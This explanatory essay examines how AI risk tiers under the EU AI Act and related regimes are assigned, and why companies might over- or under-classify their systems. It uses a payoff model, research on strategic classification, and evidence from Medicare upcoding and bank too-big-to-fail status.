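# Overstating AI risk to gain the benefits of a higher regulatory tier

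## What are risk tiers in AI rules, and who assigns them?

Many laws and company policies on artificial intelligence sort systems into risk tiers, categories based on how much harm a system could cause. The tier sets what a developer must do and sometimes what it may do. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans a handful of practices, puts extensive duties on "high-risk" systems and places few requirements on most other software. A higher tier normally means more work and cost, so the obvious way to cheat is to understate the risk, but some higher tiers also bring advantages, and a company that wants them might overstate it. How easily it could do so depends first on who assigns the tier.

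### One hiring tool, two possible answers

Suppose a company sells recruiters software that extracts skills and work history from incoming CVs and stores them in a database. A recruiter can search for "welding certificate, five years' experience" and see every candidate who matches. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the software is in the high-risk tier by default. It can leave that tier only through an exemption that the European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the filter.

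It is hard to tell whether the filter applies, because the company's product resembles two worked examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page that the Commission classifies differently. The first, a tool that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search, is exempt. The second, which takes criteria such as years of experience from recruiters and produces a shortlist of matching profiles, is high-risk. A competent lawyer could probably argue for either classification in the memo.

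The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) clarify which systems count as high-risk but leave some cases open. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it does any one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for a later assessment. The Commission wants all four exemptions read narrowly. For example, scoring or ranking CVs, or marking them "useful" and "less useful", goes beyond a procedural task. A listed system that profiles people (evaluates traits such as performance or reliability by automated processing of personal data) stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions.

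If the company classifies the tool as high-risk, it takes on the duties set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. It must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, examine its training data for gaps and bias, keep technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark, which is a manufacturer's statement that a product meets EU rules. It must also enter the tool in an EU database. For hiring systems, the Act prescribes "internal control", meaning that the company checks its own conformity and no outside body inspects the tool first.

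If the company decides that the tool is exempt, the database entry is the only one of those requirements that still applies. Before the product goes on sale, the company must also write down what the tool is for, why it would otherwise count as high-risk, which ground for exemption applies and why there is no profiling. An authority can ask to see this document at any time.

The company does not have to choose yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. Duties for the uses on the Act's own list (Annex III), which include hiring, apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026). Duties for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (Annex I), such as lifts, toys and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027). A system already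 on the market when its date arrives is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The rules for classifying a system take effect on the same dates as the duties. As of December 2026, then, no company has had to file a hiring tool in either tier, and there is no body of real filings to check for exaggeration. The guidelines are also provisional and not binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

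### Who decides

The provider of the hiring tool chooses its tier, which is called self-classification. The Act uses "provider" to mean the party that develops a system and markets it under its own name. In other regimes, a number determines the tier or an official assigns it.

Providers have the most control over the risk levels that AI companies set for themselves. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main ones. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI tracks whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, each with a matching level of security. In each case the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it classed the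 reasoning version as High in biology under its own framework. Government institutes in Britain and the United States helped test the model by agreement, but OpenAI decided the classification.

Under the EU's high-risk rules, the provider also decides which tier its system belongs in, but an authority can overrule it. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is the Annex III list, which covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Classification under Annex III depends almost entirely on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider sets in its instructions, technical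 documents and advertising. The European Commission has tried to stop providers from avoiding the tier through the way they describe their systems. A clause in the terms of service that forbids high-risk uses does not keep a system out of the tier if the sales material promotes them, and a general-purpose product counts as intended for such uses if its maker never excludes them.

Article 80 of the Act, in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, sets out a procedure for reviewing systems that the provider has classified as not high-risk. If a national authority has sufficient reason to doubt the classification, it must evaluate the system and, if the classification was wrong, make the provider comply with the high-risk duties. A provider that misclassified a system on purpose to escape those duties faces a fine. The Act has no equivalent procedure for systems that providers classify too high.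 A provider can be fined for giving an authority incorrect information, whether it overstates or understates the risk, but only if the information was given in reply to a request.

A numerical trigger leaves less to judgement. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, the upper of the Act's two tiers for such models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26, and both apply their heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California those duties include publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. According to Rijo, compute is popular with legislators because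 it is "easy to count and hard to fake". That seems largely right, although developers still count their own compute.

The European Commission has some discretion over which models belong to the systemic-risk tier. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Designation here means a public authority's decision that a model belongs to a tier. The developer must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. However a model enters the tier, its developer must test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These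 duties, unlike the high-risk ones, have applied since August 2025. A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model can also take on some of the upper tier's obligations without the label by declaring that it wants to join the full code of practice, including the part written for systemic-risk models.

In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) alone decides which AI models belong to the federal tier of "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. Developers can choose whether to give the government access before release, but assessment is not voluntary, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and the NSA need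 not tell the developer the result. A company would be unlikely to get into this tier by exaggerating a model's risk on a form. It would have to build a model that does well on a test it cannot see, or persuade the officials who run the test.

### Over-classification and its causes

Over-classification means placing a system in a higher tier than the rule's criteria warrant, and under-classification means placing it in a lower one. Both depend on the rule's criteria, regardless of how dangerous the system actually is. For example, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model in California even if its capabilities turn out to be weak. A developer that exceeded this threshold to get the frontier label would have chosen its tier strategically, but it would not have over-classified the model.

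Intended purpose creates a similar difficulty in Europe. If the maker of the CV database starts to advertise it as a tool for selecting candidates, its intended purpose changes, and the high-risk label may become correct even though the software is the same. An authority that suspected exaggeration would have to look at the advertising as well as the label.

It is unclear whether a provider may file an exempt system as high-risk anyway. Under Article 6(3) such a system "shall not be considered to be high-risk", which suggests that a provider who files it as high-risk, even out of caution, has mistakenly over-classified it. The European Commission writes instead in its draft guidelines that the provider "may exempt" the system, which suggests that the exemption is optional. The statute is the binding text, and the first reading fits it better, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle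 the point.

Where a system really does sit too high, there are at least three ways it could have got there.

The first is honest error. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, rewrote the definition of "safety component" because, according to its recitals, the old wording was so unclear that it risked pushing systems into the high-risk tier without good reason. For example, a lift manufacturer with an AI program that shortens waiting times might assume the program is high-risk because lifts are a regulated product. Under the new wording, a program that only improves performance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The recitals don't give the number of companies that had actually over-classified their systems.

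Precaution is different because the provider knows it is uncertain. The recruitment company from the opening example cannot tell whether its search function produces a shortlist. If it wrongly claims the exemption, it may have to rebuild the product under an authority's deadline, and it may be fined if the authority thinks the mistake was deliberate. Wrongly filing as high-risk would only waste money on compliance, so the company files as high-risk. It may do this to protect job applicants or only to protect itself, and the resulting label is the same.

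The third cause is that a company wants the benefits of a higher tier. Suppose the database has no matching function and is plainly exempt, but the company files it as high-risk anyway so that it can show large employers a CE mark and a declaration that the product meets Europe's strictest requirements for permitted AI. This is strategic classification, which means choosing a tier for its consequences, regardless of the evidence about the risk. The example is invented, and the incentive does not prove that any company has done this.

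From outside, it is hard to tell whether a provider filed too high by mistake, out of caution, or to gain a benefit. All three would leave an unnecessary high-risk entry in the EU database. Only providers that claim the exemption must write an assessment that might reveal their reasoning, so a provider that files too high never has to explain why it didn't claim the exemption. Clearer guidance might eventually help distinguish the three. It should reduce both mistakes and precautionary filings, since both come from doubt about where the line is, but a provider seeking a benefit would have no reason to change its filing. Motives can also mix, since a company that files high out of caution may also welcome the CE mark.

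Four kinds of benefit could motivate a provider to overstate its system's risk. One is access to data. Until the 2026 amendments, for example, the AI Act's special permission to process sensitive personal data to correct bias covered only providers of high-risk systems. Another is the prestige of building something powerful enough to need special rules. A higher tier may also keep out competitors, if its duties cost more than smaller firms can pay. The last is public money, through subsidies or government contracts.

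## When does claiming a higher tier pay?

A company that falsely files its system as high-risk to get one of these benefits also takes on the tier's duties and risks a penalty if an authority catches the false claim. We can use a simple model to see when the benefit outweighs these losses. Let B be the benefit of the higher tier (including anything the firm gains because the duties raise its rivals' costs), C the added cost of the duties, q the chance that an authority catches a false claim, and P the penalty if it does. A firm that makes a false claim loses an average of qP in penalties.

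### The payoff from a false claim

A firm with a truly low-risk system that files correctly gains nothing and pays nothing. If it files the system as high-risk, it receives B, pays C and expects to lose qP. Over-claiming therefore pays when

B − C − qP > 0

A firm with a truly high-risk system receives B − C if it files correctly. If it files the system as low-risk, it gives up the benefit, saves the cost and expects to lose qP. Under-claiming therefore pays when

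C − B − qP > 0

The two conditions cannot both hold for firms with the same B and C. Over-claiming requires the tier to be worth more than it costs, and under-claiming requires the opposite. Added together, the two left-hand sides come to −2qP, which is never above zero. The conditions remain incompatible even if the penalties for the two errors differ. So if some firms over-claim for gain while others under-claim for gain, the tier's value or cost must differ between them.

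Suppose the high-risk tier is worth 250,000 euros to every firm, an authority catches 5% of false claims, and the penalty is 1 million euros, so a false claim costs 50,000 on average. One company sells a plainly exempt CV database but already meets most of the high-risk duties because it supplies banks. Meeting the remaining duties would cost it 50,000, so it gains 150,000 by over-claiming. Another company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is truly high-risk. Building its compliance processes from nothing would cost 400,000, so it gains 100,000 by under-claiming.

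| Cost of the duties (C), in euros | Gain from over-claiming if truly low-risk | Gain from under-claiming if truly high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150,000 | −250,000 |
| 250,000 | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| 400,000 | −200,000 | 100,000 |

Any firm whose duties cost between 200,000 and 300,000 files correctly, whatever its true tier, because falsely claiming a higher or lower tier isn't worth the risk. If the authority caught 20% of false claims, that range would widen to between 50,000 and 450,000, and neither of the two companies would gain by lying.

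Of these figures, only the 400,000 comes from published estimates. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite it as the upper end of what compliance with the AI Act might cost for some systems, and they put the added development cost at up to 17%. The benefit, B, is harder to estimate and matters more. If B is zero, over-claiming always loses money, even with no penalty. Yew and colleagues seem to assume B is zero. They catalogue ways firms could obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose, and all of them reduce the firm's obligations. Because the Act was new, they had few real cases to draw on, so the catalogue is mostly a prediction from the same kind of cost comparison.

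The model uses the same penalty probability (q) and penalty (P) for claiming too high a tier as for claiming too low a tier, but the AI Act's review procedure covers only systems that providers classify too low. If the expected penalty for over-claiming is close to zero, every truly low-risk firm with costs below 250,000 gains from over-claiming, up from a limit of 200,000. The change is modest because a 5% chance of a 1 million penalty was already a weak deterrent.

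### Filing high out of doubt

The firms discussed so far all knew their true tier. The recruitment company does not, because it is unclear whether its search function produces a shortlist. It could therefore file as high-risk even if the label brought it no benefit.

Suppose B is zero and compliance costs 400,000 euros. The company's lawyers think there is a 15% chance that the tool is high-risk. If it is high-risk and the company claims the exemption, there is a 20% chance that an authority catches the error, and the fine would be 15 million euros. The expected fine for claiming the exemption is therefore 15% × 20% × 15 million, or 450,000 euros. That is more than the cost of compliance, so the company files as high-risk even though its lawyers think the tool is probably exempt.

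This result depends on harsh enforcement. With the 1 million penalty from the earlier example, the expected loss would be only 30,000 and the company would claim the exemption. A small change in legal advice could also change the result. If the lawyers said 13% instead of 15%, the expected loss would fall to 390,000 and the company would claim the exemption.

Doubt and benefit can also combine to justify claiming the higher tier. If the label is worth 250,000 to the company, the 400,000 cost of compliance falls to a net 150,000, which is worth spending if the chance that the exemption doesn't apply is above 5%. Suppose the lawyers put that chance at 10%. The expected loss from claiming the exemption is then 300,000, which is more than the net cost of compliance but less than the full cost. The company could honestly tell an authority that it was unsure, but it would have claimed the exemption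 if the label had brought no benefit.

### Too many warnings

Heavy fines for missing a risk can make warnings useless. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows this with a model of how banks report suspected money laundering. A bank examines a transaction and decides whether to file a report. The report is too short to convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns mostly from whether the bank filed one. If the government successfully prosecutes a transaction that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent transaction.

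The bank therefore makes the same comparison as the recruitment company. Even a transaction that looks clean has some chance of being laundering. The bank multiplies that chance by the chance that the government finds out and by the fine, and reports the transaction if the result exceeds the cost of filing.

In Takáts's model, banks don't monitor transactions when fines are very low. At moderate fines, they monitor and report only what looks suspicious. At higher fines, they report everything, and the government learns no more than it would from no reports. Suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank judges correctly 90% of the time. If it reports only suspicious transactions, half of its reports concern real laundering. If it reports everything, the share drops to one in ten, a rate the government already knew. The prosecution rate then falls to what it would be without reporting,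 while banks still pay for the paperwork.

Takáts found some support for this in American data. FinCEN, the US agency that collects the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999, and FinCEN complained of "defensive filing". All of this fits the model, but one cannot use national totals to separate the effect of fines from that of other changes after September 2001.

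In 2022 dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still described crying wolf as a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to address. But pressure on banks does not always produce uninformative reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied Italian banks before and after on-site inspections and found that inspections led them to file more reports, not just more low-quality ones. That is compatible with Takáts's model, in which stronger enforcement improves reporting until fines pass an upper limit, though it is difficult for a regulator to know where that limit is.

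If an AI regulator fined companies heavily for understating risk but never for overstating it, uncertain companies could fill the high-risk database with harmless systems. An inspector who picked an entry at random would then be less likely to find a dangerous one.

Needless filings are less likely with AI tiers because the duties of a high-risk tier already work like a large filing fee. A suspicious-transaction report, by contrast, took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. In Takáts's model, fines can produce well-chosen reports only if filing is costly enough compared with monitoring, so Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report. High-risk duties discourage most firms from filing needlessly, but not well-prepared firms whose added costs are 50,000. Making compliance cheaper, which most companies would welcome, could therefore bring in more unnecessary filings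 unless fines fell as well.

### What buyers can learn from a costly label

Customers also read labels, and part of B may depend on what they infer from them. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that an employer can learn something from a credential applicants choose to acquire only if it costs less for those who have the quality the employer wants. If it costs everyone the same, applicants facing the same wages all make the same choice, and the employer cannot tell them apart.

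In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers don't get the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer can then infer each worker's productivity exactly, even though education makes nobody more productive.

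Such a signal can be accurate and still wasteful. If half the workers are of each kind, an employer who could not tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5. With the signal, more productive workers get less than that after paying for their education, and less productive workers get only 1.

We can also apply Spence's condition to a high-risk label that customers take as a sign of a powerful system. A truthful firm pays C for the label, and a firm that makes a false claim pays C plus the expected penalty. If C is the same for both, they differ only in the penalty. If the duties cost 50,000 and the benefit is 250,000, the expected penalty would have to exceed 200,000 to keep false claimants out, four times the figure used earlier. In practice, C may well be lower for the false claimant, because a harmless system is easier to test and document.

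The same label could still be a good signal that a company is well run, because high-risk duties cost little for a company that already keeps orderly records and checks its data, and a lot for one that does not. A customer who sees the CE mark on an exempt CV database may be right to draw that conclusion, but should not infer that the software does anything consequential. An employer choosing a supplier might care mainly about how the company is managed, whereas a regulator deciding what to inspect needs a label that accurately reflects the risk.

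The benefit of a false claim also shrinks as more companies make one. Suppose customers pay a premium of 250,000 for the label when every holder is genuine, and the premium is proportional to the share of holders that are genuine. The well-prepared company needs 100,000 to cover the cost of its duties and its expected penalty, so it gains from a false claim as long as more than 40% of holders are genuine.

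By then, the label is also worth less to firms that are truly high-risk. When the premium was 250,000, under-claiming paid only for those whose duties cost more than 300,000, but with the premium at 100,000, it pays for any whose duties cost more than 150,000. Over-claiming by some firms can therefore cause under-claiming by others. This applies to prestige, which depends on what customers believe, but not to a legal permission to process sensitive data, which is just as useful to a firm however many others have it.

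### Gaming a published rule

Computer scientists study these problems from the rule-maker's side in the literature on "strategic classification", which asks how to design a rule when the people it sorts can see it and change their data in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who may then alter his data at a cost. In the paper's example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it used the number of books in admissions, parents could buy many books and leave them unread. The Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than he gains by being accepted, which is the same kind of test as in the payoff model. For some kinds of cost, the paper shows that the Jury can anticipate the changes and efficiently find a rule that is close to the best possible.

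Most of this work assumes that people know the rule, respond in whatever way is best for them and want the same outcome, according to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025). A model in which everyone wants the same label cannot produce both over-claiming and under-claiming. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) lets people want different labels. It gives the example of Covid-19 testing early in the pandemic, when people with paid leave often wanted a test and some people without it preferred to avoid one, for fear of losing income.

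In Sundaram and colleagues' model, r is how much more a person values the positive label than the negative one, and it can be below zero. For risk tiers, r corresponds to B − C, which is 200,000 for the company with the CV database and −150,000 for the company that ranks applicants. Each company here wants the label it should not have, which Sundaram and colleagues call adversarial preferences. They proved that the best linear rule is relatively quick to compute from data when preferences are adversarial, whereas arbitrary mixtures of preferences can make the computation intractable. Legislators do not fit their categories to data this way, so the useful point for them is that r can be positive for some companies and negative for others.

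The research on audits is closer to what a regulator does. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) considers agencies that allocate help, such as housing for homeless people, partly on the basis of what applicants say about themselves. It proves that, without audits, an agency can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring all self-reported information. This is awkward for the AI Act, because classification under Annex III depends on a purpose that the provider itself describes.

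When the agency helps everyone above a fixed score, its best use of a limited number of audits is to spread them evenly over all applicants who could have gained by lying. If it checked some lies less often, applicants would switch to those. By that logic, an authority that reviews only claims of exemption leaves overstated risk unchecked, which matters if the higher tier is worth having.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lets the rule-maker choose the chance of detection and the penalty separately. In its main example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, with a penalty of 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, lying has an expected cost of 0.3 and the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential. As with qP,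 only the product of the detection chance and the penalty affects behaviour, so a 5% chance of losing 1 million deters a company as much as a 50% chance of losing 100,000.

But the two policies are not equally fair, because audits sometimes accuse honest applicants, and a severe penalty does those applicants more harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an institution that does not bear this harm prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts it prefers lighter penalties with more detection. They also find that the best policy can leave some cheating in place, since people differ in how much they would lose if caught. Their penalty includes the loss of whatever the applicant lied to get, and so does P. A firm that forfeits a 250,000 benefit and pays a 750,000 fine has a P of 1 million.

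Much of this literature also separates cheating from genuine improvement. A student can cheat in an exam or study for it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) found that an institution that anticipates both responses sets stricter thresholds, which encourage more people to improve.

With risk tiers, this logic can become perverse, because the honest way to qualify for a high-risk label is to build a riskier system or sell an existing one for a riskier use. If a regulator got better at catching false claims, the company with the CV database might add a real ranking function. Yew and colleagues give an example of a firm changing its product to move the other way. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck and avoid the stricter environmental rules for passenger cars.

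### Unclear tiers, repeat filings and reputation

The payoff model treats the true tier as a fact that an authority can discover. When the criteria are unclear, q is instead the chance that the authority disagrees with the company's lawyers about the tier. Over-claiming is then safer, because a company with a defensible reading of the rules has not obviously lied.

Hardt and colleagues doubted that keeping criteria secret is a robust way to prevent gaming, since information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Secrecy also makes responses harder to predict. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines a rule-maker who hides the rule and assumes that people will respond roughly as if they knew it, an assumption that can mislead the rule-maker. A regulator with vague criteria has the same problem, because it has to guess what each company thinks the criteria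 are.

Companies also file more than once, and some compliance costs, such as writing procedures and training staff, come only with the first product. A company that spends 400,000 on its first high-risk system might spend 50,000 on the next, and so go from gaining by under-claiming to gaining by over-claiming. The risk of exposure also grows with time, since a 5% chance of getting caught each year becomes about 23% over five years.

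Repeated testing can make honest effort more attractive. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who faces a ladder of tests, moving up after passing and down after a clear failure. In a single test, the person cheats whenever cheating takes fewer resources than honest effort. Over many tests, honest effort has an advantage because skills last, while cheating has to be repeated for each test. If the person values next period's reward at 90% of today's and retains 80% of any skill from one period to the next, honest effort effectively takes only 28% of the resources initially put into it. It can then compete with cheating even if it initially takes three times the resources.

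A company that builds real compliance processes keeps them in much the same way. This weakens the case for claiming too low a tier but not the case for claiming too high a one, because a company that over-claims builds the same processes.

Reputation is also missing from the model. Spence left it out deliberately, reasoning that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one, but that doesn't describe AI companies well. Suppose a company would also lose future sales if it were caught overstating its risk. The company with the CV database gains 200,000 from the higher tier before any penalty, so at a 5% chance of detection, a total loss of 4 million would be needed to deter it. With the penalty at 1 million, lost sales would have to make up the other 3 million.

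Reputation probably deters companies from understating risk more than from overstating it. A customer who learns that a supplier met stricter rules than it had to may not mind much, whereas a company that hid a real danger could lose far more, especially if someone was harmed. An exception would be a company that sells the dangerous capability itself, such as a model's skill at hacking, because a customer who paid for that capability would care a great deal if the company had exaggerated it.

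## Does overstating risk happen in other fields where a higher rating pays?

There isn't a large body of AI filings to check for exaggerated risk, but some older fields have decades of records. The best come from American health insurance, where the government pays more for patients whose records make them look sicker. Economists use the term upcoding for the abuse this encourages, which is recording a case as more severe than the evidence warrants to get a higher payment. Banks are a useful contrast because they have at different times paid to reach a higher tier and shrunk to stay out of one.

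### A price change for hospitals

Since 1984, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has paid hospitals a fixed price per patient, based on the patient's diagnosis group rather than the hospital's spending. In the 1980s, 40% of the group codes came in pairs. For cardiac arrhythmia, for example, the top code covered patients who had complications or were at least 70, and the bottom code covered younger patients without complications.

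In 1988 Medicare dropped the age criterion, because patients without complications turned out to cost about the same at any age. A 75-year-old without complications now belonged in the bottom code. Medicare then recalculated the prices, and the top codes rose by 11% on average while the bottom codes fell by 6%. A hypothetical pair of codes that had paid $5,000 and $4,000 would then pay $5,550 and $3,760, so the reward for finding a complication in a patient's notes would rise from $1,000 to $1,790.

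The economist Leemore Dafny used this reform in a 2005 study of how hospitals respond to prices. Prices normally follow costs, so a hospital that records more of an expensive diagnosis after a price rise may simply have sicker patients. But the 1988 price changes were unrelated to changes in hospitals' costs. According to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of the working paper version, Dafny used a 20% sample of all Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991 to check whether patients moved into the codes that had become more valuable.

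Hospitals did shift patients into the higher-paying diagnosis in each pair, which brought them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. The shift was larger in pairs where the price gap had widened more, which is hard to explain by a general improvement in record-keeping. For-profit hospitals were more likely to do this. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the affected diagnoses or treated them more intensively, so the change was mostly in the labels. Hospitals spent the extra money on care for all their patients, not just those with the affected diagnoses.

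The reform also removed the patient's age, which is on record and was the one criterion a hospital could not exaggerate. Complications still counted, and they depend partly on what a doctor writes down. Hospitals therefore had more room for judgement just as the financial reward grew, and Dafny's result probably reflects both changes.

### Diagnoses in private Medicare plans

More than half of eligible Americans now get their Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a yearly amount for each member. The government adjusts this amount using a risk score based on the member's age, sex and circumstances, and on the diagnoses the insurer submits.

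*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His plan receives $12,000 a year for an average member and $10,943 for him. If the insurer reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, the payment for him rises 18% to $12,911. The insurer receives the increase even if it provides no extra treatment.

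Doctors in the traditional programme are mostly paid for procedures, so an additional diagnosis earns them little or nothing. Researchers can therefore use their patients as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because people who choose private plans may be healthier or sicker than those who don't. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at the average risk score of whole counties. If both programmes record illness in the same way, a county's average stays the same no matter who switches between them. But if a tenth of a county's residents, of average health, switch to private plans that score them 10% higher, the average rises by 1% although nobody has become sicker.

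Geruso and Layton found that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. This estimate assumes that the health of a county's population did not change along with its use of private plans.

The latest official estimate is in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual status report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. MedPAC compares groups that match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and residence in an institution, and assumes that matching groups are equally ill on average. It projects that risk scores in private plans will be about 10% higher in 2026 than in the traditional programme. The law requires a flat 5.9% cut, which removes part of the difference. The remaining difference of about 4% will cost Medicare $22 billion in 2026, and MedPAC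 puts the total from 2007 to 2026 at $233 billion.

The gap was larger in 2023, at 17%, before the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began phasing in a new payment formula that leaves out many of the diagnoses insurers had recorded most aggressively. CMS staff have published a lower estimate of the gap that remains after the flat cut, between 1.5 and 2 percentage points. They applied the new formula to records from 2022. As Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) pointed out in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, this assumes that insurers would not have changed what they recorded. KFF considers the CMS estimate consistent with MedPAC's, which is for four years later, because the gap tends to grow from year to year.

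None of these estimates measures false diagnoses. A private insurer may record a real disease that a doctor in the traditional programme would have left out, and MedPAC cannot separate such cases from invented ones. An insurer that searches records for real diseases because they increase its payments is classifying strategically, but it has not over-classified anyone. The estimates can also miss false diagnoses if doctors in the traditional programme record them just as often. So $22 billion is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cost of false coding.

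Laboratory data give a better idea of whether private plans have sicker members. Oseran and colleagues, in a study that MedPAC cites, found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, after adjusting for age and sex. Yet Kronick and colleagues, whom MedPAC also cites, found that insurers reported obesity 96% more often and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often. Private plan members were evidently no sicker in these respects, though diabetes really was more common among them.

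Overstatement by some insurers also puts pressure on the rest. MedPAC illustrates this with hypothetical plans that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. A plan that records enough diagnoses for an average risk score of 1.03 can offer extra benefits worth $52 a month, while a plan with a score of 0.97 can offer only $15. Even with the bonus for a top quality rating, a plan with the lower score can offer only $49. Members choose plans partly for these benefits, so insurers that record fewer diagnoses lose customers to those that record more.

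### Banks on both sides of the line

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the largest American banks had good reason to expect a government rescue if they got into trouble. Their lenders expected it too, so they charged them less interest. This made "too big to fail" a kind of tier, although regulators never published a list of such banks or said how large a bank had to be. Many people guessed that $100 billion in assets was enough.

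Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, reasoned that if too-big-to-fail status was valuable, a bank should pay more for an acquisition that would give it that status. They studied American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004 and estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in total for the eight deals that took them past $100 billion in assets. Investors also seemed to value the status, because the combined share value of the two banks rose more in these mergers than in others. The merged banks could then borrow more cheaply.

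Eight deals is a small sample, and a very large bank also gains market power and political influence, as Brewer and Jagtiani acknowledge. An earlier event they describe isolates the effect of the tier better, because it didn't change any bank's business. In 1984 the Comptroller of the Currency, a senior regulator, implied in testimony to Congress that the government could not let any of the 11 largest banks close. O'Hara and Shaw found that shares in the banks investors thought were covered gained an average of 1.3% that day, beyond what market movements would explain. The median return for the other banks was −0.22%, and those just below the cutoff did worst.

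After the crisis, governments attached duties to the status, and some companies no longer wanted it. In December 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators, designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important, which would have put it under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. MetLife sued, probably because it expected the duties to outweigh the benefits of the label. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), a federal judge struck down the designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

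Global banks can lower their tier by temporarily cutting back some of their business. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores the largest banks by how much damage their failure could do to the world's financial system, and sorts them into buckets by score. A bank that moves up a bucket must hold more capital, usually an extra 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Because the scores rely on year-end figures, a bank can reduce some of its business in late December and resume it in January, which regulators call window dressing.

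It is hard to prove that banks do this because of the score, since markets are quiet at the end of December anyway and several other rules and levies use figures from the same day. In *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) followed 70 of the largest banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks just above or below a threshold with the others, before and after the capital requirements took effect in 2016, because a bank near a threshold has more to gain from a small reduction than one in the middle of a bucket.

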